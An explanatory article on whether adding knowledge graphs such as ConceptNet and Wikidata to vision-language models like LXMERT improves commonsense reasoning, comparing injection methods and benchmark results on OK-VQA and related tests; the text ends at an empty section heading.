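# Does adding commonsense knowledge to pretrained vision-language models improve their reasoning? Testing it with accuracy by question type

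## The question, the knowledge bases and the test sets

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text together as input. One of its uses is visual question answering (VQA), which means answering questions about an image. Some questions can be answered from the image alone, such as how many cups are on a table or what colour a bowl is. Others also require outside knowledge, such as which fruit in a bowl contains the most vitamin C.

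Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to give models this kind of background knowledge from databases of facts. Knowledge injection is any method that does this, whether in training or through the model's input. The example that later sections follow most closely is *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (Shevchenko, Teney and colleagues, 2021), which used information from two such databases, ConceptNet and Wikidata, to train LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019. With ConceptNet, LXMERT's accuracy on OK-VQA, a test of questions that need outside knowledge, rose from 37.26% to 39.04%, a gain of 1.78 percentage points. It is harder to say what the gain consists of, because a model can score higher on such a test without getting better at commonsense reasoning.

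### What models learn from captions, and what they miss

Developers usually train a vision-language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general associations between images and text from a large collection of paired examples, through exercises such as restoring a word hidden in a caption. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as VQA. According to the survey *From Image to Language* (Ishmam, Shovon and colleagues, 2023), this approach replaced earlier systems that extracted features from the image and the question separately and then merged them.

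What a model can learn in pretraining depends on what people wrote in the training text. LXMERT's training text came from five datasets, two of captions and three of questions with answers, and many of the images came from the same two photo collections. Someone captioning a picture of oranges might write "a bowl of oranges on a table", but hardly anyone would add that oranges contain vitamin C, because readers already know it. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) point out in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* that text often implies commonsense facts without stating them. Question-answer pairs do not fill this gap well. To answer "Is the man eating healthy food?", a model has to recognise the food and connect it with its nutritional quality, and Shevchenko and colleagues argue that learning such connections one training question at a time would be clearly inefficient.

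They also found traces of the gap in LXMERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Words that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. In the unmodified LXMERT, the nearest neighbours of "vitamin" included "margarita" and "amphibious". After training with ConceptNet, they included "calcium" and "supplements".

These findings concern a 2019 model, and the gap has narrowed since. Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, divide the field's history into three periods: fixed knowledge bases before 2019, systems that looked up outside knowledge as needed from 2019 to 2021, and, from 2022, large models that absorb much commonsense knowledge in pretraining. Those later models learned from web-scale collections of images and text, so the gain for LXMERT is weak evidence of how much a current model would gain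 from the same facts. Even so, *Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Davis, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a new fact to a model or correcting a wrong one usually takes expensive retraining.

### Commonsense and factual knowledge

Commonsense knowledge covers everyday facts that most adults know without looking them up, such as that umbrellas keep off rain. Factual knowledge covers specific facts about named things, such as the year a building was finished. OK-VQA contains questions of both kinds. "When is best to use this toy?" (on windy days) and "Behind the mirrors shown here there is likely what kind of cabinet?" (a medicine cabinet) require commonsense. "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" (Teddy Roosevelt) and "Who invented this device?" (Frederick Graff) require facts that many adults would have to look up.

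The line between factual and commonsense knowledge can be unclear, partly because a fact may be common sense to one person and not to another. Shevchenko and colleagues discuss another question, "Levi's is a popular brand of what item shown here?" Levi's is a named company, which makes the knowledge factual, yet many adults know without thinking that it sells jeans. Most people know that oranges contain vitamin C, but fewer could say which of several dishes has the most saturated fat. A baseball fan sees at once that a runner is trying to steal a base, while someone who grew up with cricket may have no idea.

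Shevchenko and colleagues list brands, companies and products among the question categories related to commonsense knowledge, so they interpret a gain there as support for a commonsense effect. A reader who counts brands as factual knowledge would interpret the same gain differently. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem with a later test, *A-OKVQA*. They had annotators label 1,000 questions by the type of knowledge required, and reported that the boundary between commonsense knowledge and visual knowledge (for example, that muted colours suggest the 1950s) was sometimes unclear.

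### Three knowledge graphs

The databases in question are knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of the form (thing, relation, thing).

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from volunteers. A typical triple is (dog, HasA, tail). In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe a version with more than 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases in many languages, using a core set of 36 relations such as UsedFor, PartOf and CapableOf. They wanted it to cover the ordinary meanings of words and left named people and places to other resources. The links come from volunteers, online games that collect facts from players, expert-built word databases and dictionaries, including 18.1 million from Wiktionary.

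ConceptNet contains mostly facts about categories and word meanings, although researchers, including Shevchenko and colleagues, often describe it as mostly commonsense. Hwang and colleagues counted 3.4 million English triples in a slightly later version and found that 90% were taxonomic (broccoli is a vegetable) or lexical (one word is a synonym of another, or somehow related to it). The small remainder records what things are for, what people want or what causes what. A model trained with ConceptNet thus receives much more information about word meaning than everyday knowledge.

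Wikidata is an encyclopedic graph that anyone can edit. It covers historical events, celebrities, places and science, with triples such as (Eiffel Tower, country, France). Shevchenko and colleagues kept about 4.7 million of its entities after filtering, compared with about 500,000 English expressions from ConceptNet. They judged Wikidata noisier and more redundant, which they attributed to its open editing, whereas ConceptNet draws mostly on curated sources.

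ATOMIC2020 is the most focused on commonsense of these resources. Hwang and colleagues built it from 1.33 million triples about physical objects, events and social life, such as (bread, ObjectUse, make french toast). Some triples describe obstacles to plans, such as a cat allergy that may stop someone from adopting a cat. Crowdworkers wrote most of the entries, and Hwang and colleagues added 172,000 triples from ConceptNet after removing synonyms, dictionary entries and geographic facts. When other workers checked random samples, they accepted 91.3% of the ATOMIC2020 triples as always or sometimes true, and 88.6% of those from ConceptNet's commonsense subset. Shevchenko and colleagues reported no results with ATOMIC2020, so they compared a largely lexical graph with an encyclopedic one.

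### Four test sets

Ordinary VQA tests are poorly suited to measuring the effect of added knowledge. Crowdworkers estimated the age needed to answer 10,000 questions from the original VQA dataset, and judged that a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of them. *OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) cites this figure as a reason for building a harder test. Four of these harder tests recur in the literature.

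| Test set | Questions | Images | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 14,055 | 14,031 photographs | Free text |
| FVQA | 5,826 | 2,190 photographs | Free text |
| A-OKVQA | 24,903 | 23,692 photographs | One of four options, or free text |
| VCR | 290,000 | 110,000 film scenes | An option, then a reason for it |

For OK-VQA, Marino and colleagues told crowdworkers to write questions that would fool a "smart robot" and that required outside knowledge. They filtered 86,700 questions by hand and kept 34,921. Many pictures of snow came with the question "What season is it?", so a model could do well by always answering "winter". To stop models from exploiting patterns like this, they cut the set further, allowing no more than five questions with the same most common answer in the training set or in the test set. The final version has 9,009 training questions and 5,046 test questions.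 Other workers sorted every question into one of ten topics, such as sports and recreation or cooking and food, with an eleventh group for the rest.

Volunteers wrote the questions in *FVQA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) from facts. Each volunteer saw an image and a list of triples about things in it, chose a triple, such as (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees), and wrote a question that needed it, such as "Which animal in the image is able to climb trees?" Each question therefore comes with its supporting fact, which makes FVQA convenient for testing whether a system can find the right fact. About 80% of these facts come from ConceptNet, so a model trained with ConceptNet has, in effect, seen the material from which the volunteers wrote the test. This makes its gain on FVQA weaker evidence of general commonsense.

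Schwenk and colleagues designed A-OKVQA as a successor to OK-VQA because they thought OK-VQA leaned towards simple lookup and most of its questions needed little reasoning. Writers had to aim for questions that required more than recognising an object, and three other workers screened each question. The team also discarded any question that an existing VQA model answered correctly. Every question has four answer options, ten free-form answers and three rationales, each explaining in a sentence or two why the answer is right.

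Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), uses scenes from films. The model picks one of four answers and then one of four reasons for it, so random guessing gets both right one time in sixteen. In one example, people are holding umbrellas and the model has to infer that it is raining. Because the questions concentrate on people and their intentions, VCR covers social commonsense well but covers food, tools and weather much less.

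The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) still lists OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, which were written for earlier models, among the tests for multimodal large language models.

### How OK-VQA scores an answer

Free-text answers raise the problem that several can be right. Antol and colleagues, who published the original VQA dataset in 2015, solved it with a soft score that gives partial credit for agreement with a minority of human answers. They collected ten answers for each question. If *n* of the ten match the model's answer, the score is

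score = min(*n* / 3, 1)

so an answer that three or more people gave earns full marks. Marino and colleagues adopted this formula for OK-VQA but collected only five answers per question, and they count each answer twice to make ten. They also reduce words to their stems, so that "ski" and "skiing" match.

Suppose an image shows an orange, the question asks what family the fruit belongs to, and the five workers write "citrus", "citrus", "citrus", "orange" and "fruit". After doubling, "citrus" counts six times and the other two answers twice each. A model that outputs "citrus" scores min(6/3, 1) = 1, one that outputs "orange" scores 2/3 (about 0.67), and one that outputs "apple" scores 0. The original scoring code also leaves out each of the ten human answers in turn and averages the ten results. For "orange", two of the ten rounds leave one match (score 1/3) and eight leave two (score 2/3),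 so the average is 0.6.

Because of the doubling, an OK-VQA answer can only score 0, 0.6 or 1 under this procedure. A model's accuracy is its average score over all questions, so 39.04% includes partial credit for answers that only one worker in five gave, and does not mean that the model answered 39 questions in a hundred correctly.

The other tests use simpler scoring rules. In FVQA, an answer is correct if it matches the reference answer as a string, ignoring differences between singular and plural. In A-OKVQA, the multiple-choice score is the share of questions answered correctly, and the free-text score uses the same soft formula as OK-VQA. VCR counts correct answers, correct reasons, and cases where both are correct.

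### Two explanations for a higher score

When a model does better on OK-VQA after knowledge injection, the natural explanation is that it now reasons better with commonsense knowledge. Some individual answers fit this explanation. Shevchenko and colleagues asked about one test image which food was full of vitamin C. The baseline LXMERT, without added knowledge, answered "banana", while the same model with ConceptNet answered "orange".

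The rival explanation is that something else improved, such as the model's representation of words. If training with ConceptNet moves "vitamin" closer to "calcium" and away from "margarita", the model may understand questions better, including those that need no outside knowledge. Shevchenko and colleagues' results give this some support. Accuracy also rose on two tests that do not explicitly require specific outside knowledge, by 1.19 points on SNLI-VE (does a sentence follow from an image?) and 1.28 points on NLVR2 (is a sentence true of a pair of images?). They attributed these gains to richer linguistic representations. Another possibility is a dataset artefact, a regularity in the test that lets a model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Marino and colleagues caught one such artefact before release, the snow pictures for which the answer was always "winter".

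Adding commonsense knowledge could raise a model's overall accuracy either because the model uses the added facts or because it has better word representations in general. Overall accuracy cannot separate these explanations, so researchers began to compute accuracy separately for each type of question. If the added facts are responsible, accuracy should rise most on the questions that need them, a selective gain. If better word representations are responsible, accuracy should rise by about the same amount on all types, a uniform gain.

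OK-VQA made it easy to compare accuracy by question type, since every question already had a topic label. Marino and colleagues found that a component that retrieves Wikipedia articles helped most on questions about brands, science and cooking, and suggested that Wikipedia covers those subjects better. Shevchenko and colleagues applied the same reasoning to ConceptNet. This inference depends on how the questions are sorted, and OK-VQA's labels give a question's topic rather than what is needed to answer it. A question about sport may require common sense, a player's name or only a careful look at the picture.

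## Choosing a knowledge source and training it into the model

The knowledge graph ConceptNet stores information as triples that a person can read one at a time, while the neural network LXMERT stores it across about 228 million adjustable numbers, none of which stands for a fact by itself. Knowledge injection therefore always involves some translation, and the methods differ mainly in whether this happens in the model's input, in the training examples, or in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

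Shevchenko and colleagues added knowledge to LXMERT through an extra term in its training loss, adapting a technique that Goodwin and Demner-Fushman published in 2019 for text-only models. First they turned a knowledge graph into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each thing in the graph. Then they looked for phrases in LXMERT's training text that also appeared in the graph. During training, the extra term pulled LXMERT's vectors for those phrases towards the vectors from the graph.

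### Turning a graph into vectors

A useful vector for "orange" should lie close to the vectors for things related to oranges. For ConceptNet, Shevchenko and colleagues used Numberbatch, a ready-made set of vectors distributed by ConceptNet's developers. They kept only the English entries, each of which has a vector of 300 numbers. Numberbatch starts from existing vectors computed from large text collections, where words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. A procedure called retrofitting then moves words closer together if ConceptNet links them, while keeping each one near its starting point.

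For Wikidata, the team computed 200-number vectors with PyTorch-BigGraph, a program for very large graphs that adjusts the vectors until linked pairs of entities score higher than unlinked pairs. The team kept only entities with a meaningful Wikipedia page and dropped those whose names are very common words, such as "the" or "there", because these words appear in many questions and carry little meaning. The remaining 4.7 million entities have about 10 million names in total.

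Numberbatch contains information from ordinary text as well as from ConceptNet, while the Wikidata vectors come from the Wikidata graph alone. Shevchenko and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why ConceptNet helped more than Wikidata on every test. Part of any gain credited to ConceptNet may therefore come from the text-based vectors. Training with those vectors before retrofitting would have shown how much, but the team reported no such run.

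The conversion also loses information about how entries are related, because the method uses one vector for each entry and none for the relations. ConceptNet records that an orange *is* a fruit and *has the property* of being healthy, but the vectors represent both facts only as closeness between two words.

### Finding the matching phrases

The training text does not mark which phrases appear in the knowledge graph, so a simple program finds them. *Developing a System for Free-Form Visual Question Answering* (Shevchenko, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, describes the full procedure. The program starts at the first word of a sentence and looks for the longest run of words that exactly matches an entry in the graph. If it finds one, it records the match and continues after the last matched word. Otherwise it moves on by one word.

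For the question "What kind of camera lens created this photo effect?", the program finds five matches: "what kind of", "camera lens", "created", "photo" and "effect". Taking the longest match keeps "camera lens" together, which is more specific than "camera" or "lens". Little of the matched material in this example is commonsense knowledge in the usual sense, since "what kind of" is a question phrase and "created" is an ordinary verb. Much of the training signal concerns general vocabulary, which fits the rival explanation that the method mainly improves the model's representation of words.

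Exact matching is fast, but it ignores context. The word "bat" gets the same vector in a question about baseball as in one about caves. Shevchenko and colleagues write that ambiguous words are not a problem in practice, because each entry in their graphs has a unique text. This prevents a phrase from matching two entries, but the entry it matches may still have the wrong meaning. The risk is greater with Wikidata, whose millions of names include titles of films and songs that are also everyday words. The team later named ambiguity as one reason for Wikidata's weaker results, and suggested that software for recognising names and distinguishing word meanings might help.

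### The alignment loss

LXMERT stores a vector of 768 numbers for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. If a matched phrase has several pieces, the method adds their vectors together to get one vector, *c*. The graph's vector for the same phrase is *v*. The two have different lengths (768 numbers against 300 for ConceptNet), so a linear map first converts *c* to the length of *v*:

c′ = Wc + b

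Here *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of offsets, and training adjusts both. The alignment loss is the squared distance between the converted vector and the graph's vector, summed over all matched phrases *k*:

L_align = Σₖ ‖c′ₖ − vₖ‖²

The total loss adds this to the model's ordinary loss, L_main, which measures errors on tasks such as restoring a hidden word. The number λ sets how much the alignment counts:

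L = L_main + λ L_align

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the model's vector for "camera" is (1, 0) and its vector for "lens" is (0, 2), so the phrase "camera lens" has *c* = (1, 2). If *W* keeps the first number and halves the second, and *b* adds 0.5 to the first, then c′ = (1.5, 1). If the graph's vector is *v* = (1, 2), the differences are 0.5 and −1, and the loss is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

Training changes the word vectors to reduce this loss. With λ = 1, a step size of 0.1, and *W* and *b* held fixed for simplicity, "camera" moves to (0.9, 0.1) and "lens" to (−0.1, 2.1). Their sum is (0.8, 2.2), which the map converts to (1.3, 1.1). The loss falls to 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. Because both word vectors have moved, the vector for every other phrase that contains "camera" or "lens" also changes slightly.

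The model's vectors do not have to copy the graph's vectors. Because the map reduces 768 numbers to 300, a word's vector can change in many ways without affecting c′, which leaves room for information the model needs for its other tasks. But all phrases share the same map, so *W* cannot learn a separate correction for each one. To make the loss small, training has to arrange the word vectors so that their relative positions resemble those in the graph.

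The alignment loss acts on the word vectors before LXMERT combines them with each other or with the image, so it pulls the vector for "vitamin" the same way whether the picture shows an orange or a bottle of pills. The later layers, including those that connect words with images, adapt only indirectly, through the ordinary loss.

### Settings and failed variants

Shevchenko and colleagues tried six values of λ, from 0.1 to 200, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on OK-VQA validation questions. The best value was 100 for ConceptNet and 0.5 for Wikidata. The same λ can have very different effects with different graphs, because the loss is a sum over matches and its size also depends on the scale of the vectors. The two values therefore don't measure how much each graph's facts mattered. The team noticed that larger graphs needed a smaller λ, and this also held for three other knowledge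 bases in preliminary experiments.

OK-VQA has training and test questions but no official validation set. Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2022), in *VLC-BERT*, set aside 1,000 of the training questions for validation. Shevchenko and colleagues do not specify which questions they used to choose λ. If these included test questions, the reported gain on OK-VQA would be somewhat too high, because the team would have picked the λ that happened to suit those questions best.

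Adding the extra loss in pretraining helped, while adding it only in fine-tuning left accuracy on OK-VQA and FVQA about the same. Pretraining covers much more text, so it offers more matches with the graph's entries, but most pretraining tasks do not need outside knowledge. The OK-VQA fine-tuning questions do need it, but there are only about 9,000 of them. Shevchenko suggests that ordinary pretraining may have organised the network's vectors in a way that is hard to rearrange, or that the fine-tuning questions may mention too few of the graph's entries.

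Several other designs failed:

- The team measured the distance between c′ and *v* in two other ways, with cosine distance (which compares only the directions of vectors) and with smooth L1 loss (which punishes large errors less). Both gave worse results than squared distance.
- They added the knowledge vectors to the input as an extra embedding layer, next to the existing ones for the word, its position and its segment of the text. This did not improve on the baseline.
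- They tried to align the image side too. LXMERT receives a list of objects that a detector has found in the image, so they matched the detector's labels with the graph and pulled the objects' visual vectors towards the graph's vectors. The pretraining loss became smaller, but accuracy fell below the baseline on all four test sets, which the team interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

The last failure matters most for commonsense reasoning about images because, in the version that worked, knowledge reaches the model only through words. This knowledge can help when a question mentions vitamin C, but it gives little direct help with a question such as "What language is on the sign?", where the relevant clue is in the picture.

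### A graph branch and generated sentences

Other researchers kept the knowledge outside the model's word vectors and supplied it as an additional input. ConceptBERT (Gardères et al., 2020) has a separate branch for ConceptNet. It selects part of the graph and encodes it with a graph neural network, which updates each entry's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. The results then go into attention layers, which combine the model's inputs by calculating how much weight each part should get.

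Unlike the alignment method, this design still uses the graph when the model answers a question. An engineer can look up which triples went into the branch and correct a wrong one. But the model depends on selecting the right part of the graph for each question. According to Ravi and colleagues, lookups like this can fail because the graph lacks the fact or because the fact is true only in some contexts.

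Their own model, VLC-BERT, avoids lookup by generating the knowledge. It uses COMET, a language model that Hwang and colleagues and others trained on triples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Given the start of a triple and a relation, COMET writes a plausible ending, even for a combination that neither graph contains. The procedure for one question has several steps:

1. A program rewrites the question as the beginning of a statement. "What is the purpose of the umbrella?" becomes "The purpose of the umbrella is".
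2. An object detector examines the image, and the program adds the two objects it is most confident about, here a dog and a chair.
3. COMET generates five endings for each of 30 relations, 150 in all. Templates turn these into sentences such as "You are likely to find umbrella at store".
4. The program removes near-duplicates, ranks the remaining sentences by their similarity to the question, and keeps the top five.
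5. A separate language model compresses each sentence into one vector, and an attention layer merges the five vectors into a single one that VLC-BERT receives along with the question and the image.

The attention layer can also put weight on the question's own vector, which lets the model ignore the five sentences when none of them is useful. To train this behavior, Ravi and colleagues set target weights for a small part of the training questions. A sentence that contained a word from a correct answer got 0.8, and the others got 0.05. If no sentence contained such a word, the question's vector got the 0.8. The researchers then scaled the weights to add up to 1, so a single useful sentence among the five got about 76% of the weight (0.8 / 1.05).

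The generated sentences had to be merged because feeding them to the model word by word did not help at all. However, as Ravi and colleagues acknowledge, putting five sentences into a single vector inevitably loses detail. COMET's sentences can also be wrong or irrelevant, but a user can read them and see which one received the most weight, which makes individual errors easier to trace than in the alignment method.

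### Entity vectors in the question

E-BERT, which Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze developed in 2020 for text-only models, places vectors for named things directly in the input. Garcia-Olano, Onoe and Ghosh (2022), in *Improving and Diagnosing Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering via Entity Enhanced Knowledge Injection*, applied it to LXMERT. The vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, which puts ordinary words and 5.8 million Wikipedia entities in the same space. The method looks at words that appear both in Wikipedia2Vec and in LXMERT's vocabulary, and finds the linear map *W* that brings their Wikipedia2Vec vectors as close as possible to their LXMERT vectors:

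minimise Σₓ ‖W · wiki(x) − lxmert(x)‖²

The same map also works for entities, since they share a space with words. If a question mentions Barack Obama, the program inserts the converted vector for the Obama entity, then a slash, then the ordinary vectors for the words "Barack Obama". The formula resembles the alignment loss, but the map runs in the opposite direction. Shevchenko and colleagues changed the model to fit the knowledge. E-BERT instead converts the knowledge to fit a finished model, so nobody has to repeat the pretraining.

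Garcia-Olano and colleagues tested the method on KVQA, a set of 183,000 questions about 24,000 captioned images, many of them showing famous people. A typical question is "How many people in this image were born in Asia?", so KVQA tests factual knowledge far more than commonsense. They tried several ways of finding the names that should get a vector. The table gives the best result for each, averaged over five splits of the data into training and test questions.

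| Input to LXMERT | Vectors per question | Accuracy on KVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 47.54% |
| Question and caption | 0 | 50.25% |
| With vectors for people's names found by software | 2.3 | 50.69% |
| With vectors for names and other noun phrases found by software | 3.2 | 50.77% |
| With vectors for names from the dataset's own records | 1.4 | 52.83% |

The best version gained 2.58 points over the model with question and caption, and it was ahead in all five divisions. But it used the names of the people in each image, which come from KVQA's records and would not be available to a real system. When the question did not mention a name from the records, the researchers also added that name to the caption as text. The improvement may therefore come partly from telling the model who is in the picture. The study does not include a run with the added names but without the vectors,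 which would have separated the two effects. With names that software found automatically, the gain was at most 0.52 points.

The gain varied by question type. In one of the five divisions, the best E-BERT variant gained about 6 points on questions that require linking several facts, such as who founded the party of the politician in the picture. It gained 0.7 points on counting questions and nothing on yes/no questions. Plain LXMERT already answered more than 80% of the counting and yes/no questions correctly, so there was less room for improvement.

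At best, E-BERT made almost no difference on OK-VQA. Plain LXMERT averaged 43.51% over five runs, well above the baseline of Shevchenko and colleagues, probably because Garcia-Olano and colleagues started from LXMERT's published weights instead of pretraining it again. When software chose the names and phrases without filtering, 93% of the questions received vectors and accuracy fell to 40.59%. Removing overly general phrases cut the share to 29% and brought accuracy to 43.67%. Filtering by hand cut it to 18% and gave 43.61%. Both filtered results are within the normal variation between runs of plain LXMERT's score.

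Accuracy fell by almost 3 points without filtering, which shows that irrelevant knowledge can make the model worse. One KVQA question asked whether a man, Duke Cunningham, was born after the Second World War. The model answered correctly without vectors. It answered incorrectly after software found the name "Top Gun" in the text and inserted a vector that may have been for the 1986 film instead of the US Navy school. Even with the correct vector for Cunningham, the model answered incorrectly.

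### Training on riddles

*Improving Commonsense in Vision-Language Models via Knowledge Graph Riddles* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2023) attached knowledge to images, whereas the methods above all attach it to words. Ye, Xie and colleagues gave several popular models the sentence "This tastes sour" with a picture of lemons and a picture of chocolate cake, and none of the models preferred the lemons. They traced the problem to the training captions, which consist largely of nouns for visible things. ConceptNet contains many more verbs that express relations, such as "used", "want" and "requires".

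DANCE generates new captions from ConceptNet. For an image with the caption "A cat with a box in an office", a program extracts the nouns "cat", "box" and "office" and looks up the triples that contain them. It discards triples with a low weight in ConceptNet and replaces the name of the thing in the image with "this item", "this person" or "this place". The triple (cat, IsA, animal) becomes the riddle "this item is a type of animal", which the program pairs with the image. Because the riddle does not contain the word "cat", the model has to connect the property with what the picture shows instead of associating the words "cat" and "animal".

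Ye and colleagues applied this to about 14 million images and obtained roughly 400 million image-riddle pairs. Because riddles far outnumbered ordinary captions, they started with riddles as half of the training examples and steadily lowered the share to 10%. The models with and without riddles trained on the same images for the same number of steps, so extra training time does not distort the comparison.

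The DANCE researchers built their own test from ConceptNet and photographs unseen in training. For each riddle, a model ranks 50 images, of which 1 to 15 are correct. A random order scores about 24% and people score about 80%. DANCE raised the larger of two models from 40.3% to 57.2%. On riddles about facts withheld from training, the same model rose from 40.2% to 54.6%. The second gain is better evidence than the first, but the withheld facts still came from ConceptNet and the riddles had the same form as those in training. A model can therefore gain partly by getting used to phrases like "this item is used for".

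OK-VQA offers a more independent check, because its questions were not made from ConceptNet.

| Model | Without riddles | Riddles for one image collection | Riddles for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 29.45% | 33.14% | not reported |
| Larger model | 37.56% | 38.55% | 39.25% |

(Ye and colleagues' printed table has 33.14 and 37.56 the other way round, but the gains they state in the text, and a second table, fit the order given here.)

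The smaller model gained 3.69 points and the larger one 1.69 at most, perhaps because larger models had already learned more of the knowledge from ordinary captions. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the tables don't report variation between runs. The share of riddles also mattered. The smaller model scored 30.32% with a constant 50% share, 32.48% with a constant 30% share, and 33.14% with the falling share.

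DANCE also slightly improved another model, ALBEF, on two tests that do not focus on commonsense, by 0.55 points on ordinary VQA and 0.65 on NLVR2. As with the alignment method, some of the benefit seems to be general.

Timing had an effect similar to the one Shevchenko and colleagues observed. On withheld facts, the smaller model gained about 12 points when riddles were included in pretraining, but only about 2 when they were used in fine-tuning alone. The two methods work very differently, so this agreement suggests that knowledge is easier to add while a model is still forming its basic representations.

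### Cost, errors and readability

None of these designs is best in every respect. The table compares them on the points that matter most to someone choosing one.

| Design | New pretraining | Extra work for each question | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss | Yes | None | The graph, before training |
| ConceptBERT | Yes | Select and encode part of the graph | The selected triples |
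| E-BERT in LXMERT | No | Find names and insert vectors | The list of inserted names |
| VLC-BERT | No, but extra training on ordinary VQA | Detect objects, generate and rank sentences | The sentences and their weights |
| DANCE | Yes | None | The riddles, before training |

Shevchenko and colleagues describe the overhead of their method as minimal, which is true for someone who plans to pretrain a model anyway, but someone who already has a finished model has to run the whole pretraining again. With all five of LXMERT's datasets, this took four GPUs up to eight days, while fine-tuning on OK-VQA took one GPU about three hours. Ye and colleagues used 32 GPUs, each more powerful than these. E-BERT takes the least compute to try because it needs only fine-tuning.

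With the alignment loss and DANCE, developers would have to pretrain the model again to fix an error in the knowledge. They would first correct the graph and compute new vectors for the alignment loss, or delete the wrong riddles for DANCE. In VLC-BERT, a filter could remove a false sentence before it reaches the model, with no training.

Ye and colleagues argue that the extra training is worthwhile because a model that learns with added facts in its input also needs such facts when it answers questions, and they are often unavailable. A model that has learned the facts in training needs no lookup, so it cannot fail because a lookup returned the wrong entry.

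Putting knowledge in the input also makes it easier to study how the model uses it. Garcia-Olano and colleagues used two methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. One method ranked an inserted vector among the five most important items in about 9% of questions. The models answered 59.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 51.0% overall. The vectors may not explain this difference, because questions with a clearly identified person may be easier. For the most accurate version, the pattern reversed, with 42.7% of those questions answered correctly.

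The evidence for all five designs comes from models that are small by current standards. Garcia-Olano and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3, which other researchers were already using for OK-VQA, had 175 billion parameters, more than 700 times as many as LXMERT. The 2025 review by Davis and colleagues does not add evidence on larger models, because it deliberately covers only methods that add knowledge while a model is answering, not during training. It lists the alignment method among those that encode graph facts as input, but this is a mistake because Shevchenko's trained model runs without the graph and without any change to its design.

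## Comparing the trained model with a fair baseline

The gain from knowledge injection is the enriched model's accuracy minus the baseline's, so it depends equally on both. In a fair comparison, the two models have the same network, training data, length of training and test questions, and differ only in the added knowledge. Shevchenko and colleagues came close to this by training LXMERT with and without the alignment loss, using the same code and datasets, and averaging each score over three random seeds (runs that differ only in random choices, such as the order of the training examples).

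### Overall results of the alignment method

With ConceptNet, accuracy rose on all four tests.

| Test set | LXMERT | LXMERT with ConceptNet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 37.26% | 39.04% | 1.78 |
| FVQA | 52.30% | 54.27% | 1.97 |
| SNLI-VE | 74.05% | 75.24% | 1.19 |
| NLVR2 | 71.31% | 72.59% | 1.28 |

Neither SNLI-VE nor NLVR2 explicitly requires outside knowledge. Both mainly involve recognising, comparing and counting visible things. In SNLI-VE, the model decides whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For "Hockey players hugging", the baseline wrongly answered that the photograph supported the sentence, while the model with ConceptNet correctly chose contradiction. In NLVR2, the model judges statements about pairs of photographs, such as "All of the bottles in the right image are unlabeled". Outside knowledge might still help a little.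 Shevchenko and colleagues included SNLI-VE because the researchers who built it suggested using outside knowledge to improve results.

In points, the two knowledge tests gained the most, but they also had the most room for improvement. The baseline was 62.74 points short of a perfect score on OK-VQA, and adding ConceptNet raised accuracy by 1.78 points, or 2.8% of that gap. The corresponding figures are 4.1% for FVQA, 4.6% for SNLI-VE and 4.5% for NLVR2, so by this measure OK-VQA gained the least. Neither measure is clearly right, because the questions the baseline got wrong may be much harder on one test than on another. The overall results are weak evidence that the knowledge helped most where questions needed it, and better word vectors alone might have produced the same gains.

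The table also reports the best training variant for each test. The OK-VQA figure comes from a model that used the alignment loss only in pretraining, while the other three come from models that used it in both stages. The gains look less uniform when the same variant is used for every test.

| Stage with the alignment loss | OK-VQA | FVQA | SNLI-VE | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | +1.78 | +1.78 | +1.13 | +0.30 |
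| Fine-tuning only | −0.27 | −0.11 | +0.75 | −0.49 |
| Both | +1.30 | +1.97 | +1.19 | +1.28 |

Someone who had to pick one variant in advance would have gained 1.30 points on OK-VQA with the loss in both stages, or only 0.30 points on NLVR2 with the loss in pretraining alone.

Adding knowledge only during fine-tuning barely improved accuracy, except on SNLI-VE. That dataset has more than half a million examples, so its training set may contain more phrases that match the knowledge graph. But accuracy fell on NLVR2, even though it has about 107,000 examples.

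### ConceptNet and Wikidata

Shevchenko and colleagues tested Wikidata only with reduced pretraining, on two question-answering datasets instead of the full five. They ran ConceptNet in the same setting, so the two graphs can be compared directly. The table again shows the best variant for each test.

| Test set | LXMERT | With ConceptNet | With Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 36.71% | 38.12% | 37.43% |
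| FVQA | 50.38% | 51.94% | 51.00% |
| SNLI-VE | 73.57% | 74.26% | 73.60% |
| NLVR2 | 67.88% | 69.69% | 68.27% |

Wikidata added 0.72 points on OK-VQA, about half of what ConceptNet added. The two runs also differed in λ and in how the team obtained the vectors, so ConceptNet's larger gain is not good evidence that commonsense knowledge helps more than factual knowledge.

Wikidata's small gains fit a selective pattern somewhat better. They were 0.72 and 0.62 points on the two knowledge tests, compared with 0.03 on SNLI-VE and 0.39 on NLVR2, where scores varied by more than that between runs. ConceptNet's largest gain in this setting was 1.81 points, on NLVR2.

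Pretraining on all five datasets instead of two raised the plain model's OK-VQA score by 0.55 points, less than adding ConceptNet did. It raised the NLVR2 score by 3.43 points, almost twice as much as ConceptNet did.

### The LXMERT score that the team could not reproduce

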